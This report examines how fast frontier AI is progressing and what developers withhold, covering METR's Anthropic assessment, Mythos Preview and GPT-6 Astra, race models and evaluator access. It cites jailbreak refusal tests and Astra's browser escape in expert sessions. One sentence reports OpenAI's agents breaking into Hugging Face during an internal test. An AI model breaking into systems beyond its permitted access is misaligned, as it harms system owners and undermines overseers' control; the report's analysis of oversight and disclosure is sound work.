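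OpenAI's steady index is hard to reconcile with its pretraining loss, which has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026. Gains from later training may have slowed just as pretraining sped up, or the index may have started rising faster recently, which an average would not show. If OpenAI gained 12 points a year until February 2026 and about 19 a year afterwards, the average since August 2025 would still be 16.4. A series of dated scores would show whether the rate changed.

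Anthropic's 29 points are on a different scale from Epoch AI's index. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index and about 15 on Anthropic's. A point on Anthropic's index therefore seems to represent slightly less progress than a point on Epoch AI's. Applying METR's ratio to Epoch AI's scale gives a recent pace of about 24 points a year (1.9 × 12.5), still well above the public trend.

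### Which past to compare with

Even for public models, the rate of progress depends on the starting date. The averages below use scores from Epoch AI's table and run from the best model at each starting date to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November 2025.

| Starting model | Date | ECI | Average points per year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 15.9 |
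| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 14.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 12.7 |

The best score rose by almost 16 points in less than ten months, from Claude 3 Opus to o1. An average rate of progress includes this jump if it starts with Claude 3 Opus but not if it starts with o1. Someone could therefore make progress look fast or slow by choosing the starting date, even if they reported every score accurately.

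Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that depends less on such choices. It fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that keeps getting steeper), and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. If a curve that bends upwards predicts better than a straight line, that is evidence of acceleration. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, again linked to reasoning models.

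On Epoch AI's index, that acceleration dates from April 2024, when the industry's pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Whether a company is "accelerating" now depends on which of these paces one uses as the baseline:

| Baseline | Anthropic's recent pace (about 24) | OpenAI's recent pace (16.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The industry before April 2024 (about 8) | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
| The best public models since late 2024 (about 14.5) | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
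| Anthropic's own earlier pace (12.5) | 1.9 times | |

Sources also describe METR's baseline differently. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The Associated Press quoted METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress in that year as between October 2023 and October 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) described the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025. This makes little difference here, because Anthropic's public scores rose by about 13 points in those twelve months and by about 12.5 points a year over METR's longer period.

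The choice of baseline matters more when a rule depends on it. Cotra summarises Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to its research. If each company measures itself against its own past, a company that used to progress slowly will cross such a threshold sooner than one that was always fast, even if both now progress at the same rate.

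### How one company can speed up alone

In February 2024, Anthropic had the best public model, Claude 3 Opus, with a score of 126.6. By August 2025, its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 143.8, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year and the best score overall by about 16. A company that has fallen behind can improve faster than the leader for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. Naam says much of Anthropic's acceleration was this kind of catching up.

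A simple case shows why the frontier might not speed up at all. Suppose that the leading company scores 150 and gains 14 points a year, and that a second company at 144 doubles its pace from 14 points a year to 28:

| | Start | After 5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 150 | 155.8 | 164 |
| Second company | 144 | 155.7 | 172 |
| Best score | 150 | 155.8 | 172 |

For the first five months, the best score rises exactly as before. If the second company then runs out of methods to copy and slows back down to 14 points a year, the best score never rises any faster. If the second company keeps its new pace, the best score also starts rising twice as fast, but only after that company has caught up.

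By a rough estimate from the real scores, catching up could account for about half of the increase that METR found. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about 4 points behind OpenAI's. To catch up within a year, while the frontier rose by 14.5 points, Anthropic had to gain about 18.4 points, or 1.5 times its old pace of 12.5 points a year.

The other half would put Anthropic's best internal model about 5 points ahead of the best public models. At the frontier's usual rate, that is a little over four months of progress, about as long as Anthropic has kept some of its models unreleased. Rivals with unreleased models may be just as far ahead of the public models. Anthropic's pace could therefore have nearly doubled even if the frontier as a whole, including every developer's internal models, did not accelerate. These estimates are rough because the starting scores are uncertain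 by several points.

The acceleration still matters, because a company that has just caught up and is still improving at nearly twice its old rate will soon move the frontier forward too. Outsiders would need the scores of OpenAI's and Google's internal models on the same dates to find out whether that is happening.

The opposite can happen too, with a total that accelerates although no company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. With invented starting values and steady growth of 3.5 and 10 times a year, the effect looks like this:

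| | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| After 1 year | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2 times |
| After 2 years | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1 times |
| After 3 years | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6 times |

The same can happen with capability scores. When a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one, the best score starts rising faster, even though neither company has changed its pace.

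### How release delays distort the rate

A constant delay before release only makes outsiders late to notice a change, but a delay that grows or shrinks makes the rate itself wrong:

observed gain in a year = true rate × (1 + delay at the start − delay at the end)

Suppose that true progress is 14 points a year and that the disclosure delay falls from six months to two during the year. Outsiders start the year seeing what the company had six months earlier and end it seeing what the company had two months earlier. In twelve months, they therefore see sixteen months of progress, or about 19 points.

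| Delay at the start | Delay at the end | Progress that outsiders see | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months' worth | 14 points |
| 6 months | 2 months | 16 months' worth | 18.7 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 months' worth | 9.3 points |

The observed pace in the second row is twice that in the third, although the company improves at the same speed in both. Shrinking delays can make progress look faster only temporarily, because a six-month delay can shrink by at most six months. Progress can keep looking slower than it is for as long as companies hold each new model back longer than the last. Delays were probably growing in late 2026, since Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule, so public scores may now understate the pace of progress.

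Small changes in delay can noticeably alter the apparent pace of progress. If OpenAI's true pace were 16.4 points a year and its delay grew by slightly under two months over a year, its releases would appear to improve by only 14 points that year. That alone could explain the gap between OpenAI's index and Epoch AI's.

Including unreleased models removes the problem only if all models are dated the same way. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by when most staff could use them. If the older models in the same series are dated by launch, recent progress looks faster than it was. With a typical gap of two months between staff access and launch, the last twelve months on the chart would cover fourteen months of progress, exaggerating the recent pace by about 17%.

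### What caused the speed-up

METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while Jakub Pachocki attributed most of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to long-term research and investment in computing power. These explanations are compatible, because METR was describing all of Anthropic's model development and Pachocki was describing one stage at a different company. Anthropic has moved towards METR's view. Days before METR published, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

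According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster spending and growth in other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, reports similar doubts among METR's critics, who included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some objected to a lack of empirical rigour, partly because of Anthropic's redactions. Others observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

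Fast growth in spending is not enough to explain an acceleration, because growth by a constant factor supports only steady progress. Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, gives American spending on computing power as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending grew by the same factor of 2.4 each time, even though the yearly increase rose from $53 billion to $129 billion. However, these figures cover the whole country and stop near the start of Anthropic's faster period. Anthropic's own spending may well have grown by a larger factor in 2026, since its revenue was growing so quickly.

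METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to run experiments and agents. Hyperdimensional points out that Anthropic's programming, experiment design, data generation and analysis all run on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. It adds that every frontier company has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

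This objection is important, but computing power and AI aren't quite rival explanations, because agents can't run without chips and extra chips for agents are useless without capable agents. Suppose a company's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, but would be 1.2 without its agents and 1.3 without the additional chips. AI caused 80% of the increase by the first comparison, and computing power caused 70% by the second. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 150% because part of the increase required both inputs. Some of the disagreement between METR and its critics may come from using different comparisons.

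People can, however, use extra chips for experiments without any help from AI. Cotra's calculation of how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers depends heavily on this. She was not part of METR's project and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the company's algorithms, so their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If each used to contribute 1 unit a year, doubling the total from 2 to 4 with the same growth in training compute would require algorithms to contribute 3, which means algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as training compute, algorithmic progress must be only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

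The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need both working time and computing power for experiments to find a better algorithm. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

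The agreement is less impressive if experiment compute has also grown. The table takes the case where algorithms improve three times as fast and leaves out the adjustment for easy ideas:

| Experiment compute compared with its old trend | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 9 times |
| Twice as much | 4.5 times |
| Four times as much | 2.25 times |

The same doubling of progress could therefore mean that AI makes researchers nine times as fast, or that it makes them about twice as fast and they have four times as many chips. METR saw computing figures for many areas and considered whether experiment compute might be a bottleneck, but the public can't tell where Anthropic falls in this table.

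The cause also affects what people should fear. Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps make more of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. Iron tools are an example of weak recursion, because smiths used them to make more iron but still ran the forge themselves. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at both companies and almost none of strong recursion, and suspects that people still specify most of the tasks on which METR measured progress. That fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists staff. But the author accepts that weak recursion can still bring dangerous abilities sooner.

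### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful single figure would be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing power a company now needs to match one of its earlier models. If Anthropic needs a quarter of the computing power to reproduce last year's model, its efficiency has risen fourfold. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in this figure over time. They also predict different results from an experiment in which some teams keep the newest agents and others go back to older ones, with equal computing power for both:

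| Main cause | Efficiency over time | Teams that go back to older agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Rises faster as agents improve | Clearly slower |
| More computing power for experiments | Rises faster when new chips arrive | Almost as fast |
| Long-term research paying off | Jumps, then rises more slowly | Almost as fast |
| Catching up with rivals | Rises faster until the company draws level | Almost as fast |

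A company that believes its agents are very valuable would be giving up a lot by withholding them from some projects, but an experiment like this could be small. A developer could choose 40 short projects, assign the newest agents to 20 of them at random, and have people who don't know which projects used the agents judge the results. Unlike the staff surveys that METR criticised, the experiment would not rely on what staff think of their own productivity. It would still miss benefits that appear only over many months, such as a research direction that nobody would have tried without AI.

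OpenAI nearly ran such a test by accident when it restricted the use of Astra in August 2026. Figures on how much the affected projects slowed down would be informative, although those projects still had some AI help because most of the freed computing power went to other models.

### A minimum set of measurements

Economists have begun to work out which figures matter most. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) models AI research as a set of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% better AI makes research labour 0.6% more productive, and 1% more productive labour makes the resulting AI 0.5% better, the product is 0.3. A 10% improvement would then bring a further 3%, followed by 0.9%, and the effect would die out. With a product above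 1, each round would be larger than the last. Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be strengthening. The paper also includes a wish list of figures that companies could feasibly measure and publish.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models when AI progress could keep accelerating without additional chips or human staff. In the model, AI has to both take over more research tasks and do more with each unit of computing power, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Capability seemed to be improving fast enough, but whether efficiency was too was on a "knife-edge". Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more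 than everything else in the model combined. Yet Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment.

A minimum set would therefore need at least five items from each developer:

- The score of its best internal model on a common set of tests, with the dates when staff gained access and when the public did.
- Pretraining loss in bits per byte, on a text that no developer has seen.
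- The computing power needed to match a fixed earlier model, separately for pretraining and later training.
- Computing power for training, experiments and agents, along with the number of research staff.
- Success on a fixed mix of real research tasks, including vague ones that a program can't grade.

The last item guards against the risk Wu describes, in which AI systems improve at AI research benchmarks but not at broader work of economic value. The share of Anthropic's work led by AI would be useful to add, but it isn't essential for measuring the pace of progress.

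All developers would have to report for the same dates, whether or not they had a model to launch. When they introduced new tests, they would also need to keep running the old ones for a while. Otherwise, if a model scored 60 on the old test and 45 on its replacement, a reader might mistake the change of test for a loss of ability. For sensitive quantities such as experiment compute, a developer could set the first value to 100 and report later values relative to it. This would show growth without revealing how many chips the developer has.

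Quarterly reports of this kind would show a large acceleration fairly soon. Anthropic's old and recent pace differ by about 11 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, and that difference would exceed the seven-point range for a single model's score after about seven months. The smaller difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year would take almost three years. Scores from many models would shorten both periods, as would tests with more tasks that the best models only sometimes solve.

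## What developers withhold for competitive, security and misuse reasons

Developers withhold information to keep it from competitors, to protect their systems from theft, and to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. Most figures that would show the public how fast a developer is progressing would also show its competitors. Companies often give these reasons together, but each applies to different information, so a good argument for withholding one item may not justify withholding another.

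### What each reason covers

A published capability score lets rivals compare their progress with the company's. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Jakub Pachocki wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. A rival that learns it is behind may spend more or change its plans, but it still has to work out how to catch up.

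A developer that explains what caused a gain can save a rival the work of finding out. For example, it might reveal that most of the gain came from one change in how it selects training data. Developers therefore have a much stronger competitive reason to withhold the causes of gains than to withhold scores.

Sam McCandlish's safety argument for the redactions in METR's assessment is hard to separate from Anthropic's commercial interest, because both are reasons to withhold the same facts. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that METR's full report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. He argued that such numbers can't be very sensitive, because OpenAI published its own. This is partly persuasive, but a company that believes it is ahead may gain staff and investors by publishing such numbers, while publishing them could embarrass a company that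 is behind.

Mowshowitz also raised a legal obstacle. Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock market listing, and shareholders could ask why a newly published figure was not in the prospectus. The quiet period is temporary, and a listing alone doesn't prevent disclosure. Microsoft is a public company and published its loss within days of OpenAI.

For security reasons, developers withhold details about the systems that hold their models. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A thief would benefit from knowing where the company stores the weights, which employees can access them and what the monitoring misses. OpenAI wrote that raising the security of its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

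Very little of this information is about the pace of progress. Knowing when staff gained access to a model, or how it scored on a mathematics test, would hardly help someone steal it, except by showing that there is something worth stealing. A report can often protect security with almost no loss to readers. For example, the code names in METR's assessment make it harder to match its findings with leaked messages, but readers can still plot the models' scores.

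Misuse is a concern when evidence of an ability also shows how to use it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes two kinds of test that raise this problem. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model can supply a skill that experts think attackers need but lack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

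Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. Policymakers can see from those two numbers how much the model helps. The full results would show which steps the novices failed at and where the model helped most, which an attacker would also want to know. But an outside expert who doubted the 25% would need the same details to check it.

The reasons also expire at different times:

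| Reason | Information it covers best | When it weakens | What a developer could usually still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Causes of gains, research plans, numbers of chips | When rivals find the same methods | Scores, dates, and growth relative to a starting value |
| Security | Storage of the weights, access rights, gaps in monitoring | When the developer replaces the system or closes the gap | An outside reviewer's verdict on the protection |
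| Misuse | Unfixed software flaws, results for each step of an attack | For a flaw, when users install the fix; for biological weapons, perhaps never | The overall result of a test |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Temporary secrecy is relatively easy to justify for cyberattack capabilities, because a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people fix it. Anthropic relied on this in April 2026, when it announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do but withheld the model from the public.

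Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model's 244-page system card was, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

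Anthropic held back the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a longer text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but changing one letter of the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly those words by 7 April.

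Publishing a hash of a claim lets a company delay disclosure without asking for complete trust, but the hash proves only the claim's date and wording. It can't show that a flaw was serious, or that the model found it rather than an employee. Publishing hashes also makes selective reporting easier to notice. If a company publishes 1,000 hashes and eventually explains 400, readers know that 600 claims remain unexplained.

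The software's maintainers provided a better check. They had fixed all the flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement, so at least those flaws were real. The claim that there were thousands of flaws depended on the word of Anthropic and its partners until more fixes came out. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could prepare before everyone else. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Everyone who uses the partners' software benefits from the fixes, but a hospital with its own ageing system, or a bank outside the programme, learned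 only that more capable attackers were probably coming.

Google was a launch partner, so a direct competitor could try Anthropic's best model months before most of Anthropic's own customers could. In this case, limiting misuse meant giving up some competitive secrecy. The secrecy was also temporary, as Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualified security professionals on 6 October, six months after the announcement, through a programme with three levels of access.

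### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra with less evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The company had come to this conclusion only the night before.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. The August notice contained no test scores. Defenders could learn from it that something important might have changed, but not what they needed to fix.

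OpenAI published the evidence 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), which rated the model Critical. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can attack software through known flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI wrote a new test with 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system.

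OpenAI planned to release Astra but restrict its advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, then extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Its published cyber results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access. Someone who tests the ordinary product will therefore see much weaker hacking ability, partly because the model refuses requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

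Refusals like these can make a newer, more capable model look less capable than its predecessor. Suppose the older model could complete 50 of 100 attack tasks and the newer one 80, and each refused at the rates above. An outside tester would record about 20 successes for the older model and 7 for the newer one. As safeguards improve, tests of released products become a worse guide to what the underlying models can do.

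A government tester can avoid this problem if the developer supplies a version of the model without the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, can report how often such a version completes a simulated attack, without revealing how it does so. Outsiders could then confirm that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and by roughly how much. They would still need the unpublished attack itself to confirm what OpenAI said about the unnamed browser. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra.

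Independent tests are especially useful here because OpenAI also sells cybersecurity defenses. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. An announcement that a model can break into well-protected software is a safety warning, but it also advertises the model to the companies that write such software. OpenAI's caution may well be sincere, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release despite the expense.

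### Can disclosure speed up a race?

Some researchers worry that companies will take more risks if they can see how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

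A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The authors then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, for three situations:

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner, up to 1 |
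|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | *μ* / (*e* × number of teams) |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* / (1 + *e* × (number of teams − 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | lead over the second team / *e* |

If two teams have full enmity and the leader, with a capability of 1.5, knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public and the rival has 1.4, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1, because any more caution would let the rival win, and the risk rises to 90%. If the rival has only 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety, and the risk is zero. Information can therefore greatly raise or lower the danger, depending on the gap it reveals.

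Averaging over all the possible gaps with the formulas in the paper gives these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and his co-authors called this the curse of too much information. The risk is lowest in the column where teams don't even know their own capability. In 2013 they thought real AI researchers were close to that position, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies that measure every model they train are no longer in that position. The practical choice today is between the last two columns, and publicity raises the risk in some rows and lowers it in another.

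Luck plays no part in this model, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed that. They gave each of two states a chance of winning that depends on its performance, *k*:

chance that state 1 wins = *e*^(*m* *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* *k*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

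They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, it stops being safer at about *m* = 6. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little, so the reduction in competition has the larger effect. At very high decisiveness, the model behaves like Armstrong's.

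Much therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is, which may differ by prize. In the market for AI products, a close second still earns billions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the best public model at some point since 2024. That suggests low decisiveness, which favours openness. But a company that expects the first fully self-improving AI to bring a permanent lead will treat the race as highly decisive, even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues also associate decisiveness with technologies that build on existing ones and progress predictably, and frontier models fit that description fairly well.

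The paper's historical examples suggest that knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, sped up competition by showing the Americans that a close rival had just beaten them. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its neighbours. These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, and one could choose others, so they are weak evidence about which effect is more common.

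*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of maximum risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave in the same way, the most dangerous disclosure would be one from which a company learns that it is losing. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that this depends on how hostile the competitors are. In the model, when hostility is only moderate, the competitor that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

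Secrecy and racing may also go together because racing causes secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that races are likely to make developers more secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If so, secrecy would not prevent a race that had already begun, and it would leave fewer people able to object to the race.

### What an agreement to slow down requires

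Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once. They can't make an agreement, watch each other or respond to cheating. Armstrong and his coauthors note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when companies can do these things.

In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research can handle the more advanced of the two AIs. Once that AI exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. If both firms develop AI at speed *g*, a strategy called pacing, they stay safe and still make progress.

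A firm tempted to break away weighs the extra profit from a lead against the risk of disaster and the chance that its rival will start racing too. Hidden models make breaking away more attractive, because the rival responds only when it sees them. If models stay hidden for a time *L* and the rival works at a fraction *g* of full speed, a firm at full speed builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before anyone notices. If *g* is one half, four hidden months give the firm a lead worth two months of full-speed work.

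Whether pacing survives depends on the rate of disaster, *λ*. Let *α* measure how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers it. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the danger is too small to hold anyone back, and pacing fails however open the firms are. If *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last despite any delay. Between these values, it lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. The table works this out for a constant rate of disaster and invented values (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, and a discount rate of 0.3 a year):

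| Rate of disaster beyond the safe level, per year | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

The exact numbers of months don't apply to real companies, but the pattern is useful. Openness matters most when firms think the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Even then, it makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however long the delay is.

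The model also assumes that hidden AI models bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Hidden models can speed up research, so a company that secretly broke an agreement could gain a larger lead than the model allows.

Other agreements require the parties to know roughly how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the competitor behind it gives up a dangerous technology in return. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for gaps of certain sizes. Each side would therefore need a fair idea of the other's progress to judge whether the pact was worth making.

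These arguments for openness concern capability levels and dates. A company can check whether a rival has kept its promise without knowing how the rival improved its model, and perhaps without knowing the model's score. A trusted inspector could support an agreement by confirming that each company is still below the agreed limit, without telling close rivals exactly how close they are. That would avoid most of the danger in Armstrong's model while giving Fudenberg and Koh's firms much of what they need.

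### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

Developers and evaluators have tried or proposed several compromises between full publication and silence:

| Compromise | What it protects | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide figures | Each company's position | Who is ahead, and by how much |
| Delayed publication | A temporary lead, or time to fix flaws | The chance to react early |
| Results without causes | Methods that rivals could copy | The means to judge whether progress will continue |
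| Confidential reports to governments | Nearly everything, from the public | The ability to judge the evidence or the official response |
| Embedded evaluators | Raw data and methods | Most of the evidence behind the evaluator's verdict |

Industry-wide figures are the form of disclosure that reveals least about each company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry, and this plan led to METR's four-company report. Combined figures can show policymakers whether the industry as a whole is speeding up, but with so few companies, they protect each one less than they appear to. If four developers average 160, and three have published scores of 155, 158 and 160, the fourth must have scored 167.

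A few months of secrecy about a software flaw gives people time to install a fix and does the public little harm. But when developers delay disclosing their progress, outsiders fall further behind as progress speeds up, even if the delay stays the same length. Delay also weakens an agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

OpenAI's losses and METR's public assessment of Anthropic are both results published with little explanation of their causes, so they are better evidence of a past speed-up than of what comes next. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge future progress.

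Confidential reports let officials prepare before the public knows. Anthropic, for example, discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government. Officials can also see material that no company would publish, such as details of an unfixed flaw. But citizens can't tell whether the government understood the warning or acted on it, and a government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors has reasons to keep quiet. Other countries, whose hospitals and banks run the same software, may not be told.

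Confidential review by a private body has some of the same limits. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also knew the contents of five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Readers got a better-informed opinion than they could have formed themselves, but had to take much of it on trust.

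Embedded evaluators would go further, because they would work inside a company continuously instead of visiting for one project. They could see a new model when staff first use it, follow up on a suspicious result the same day, and notice if the company changed how it measured something. In his September essay, Dario Amodei named METR as suitable, and Sam Altman supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's, ETV Bharat reported. McCandlish said that METR's assessment of Anthropic was separate from this commitment but showed why such evaluators were a good idea. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the hidden period on which their result depends.

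Continuous access also creates problems. An evaluator who works inside two competing companies will know secrets that each would want to learn from the other. A company might therefore insist on its own evaluator, and the public would then find verdicts hard to compare because they came from different people using different methods. Evaluators who work with the same company staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

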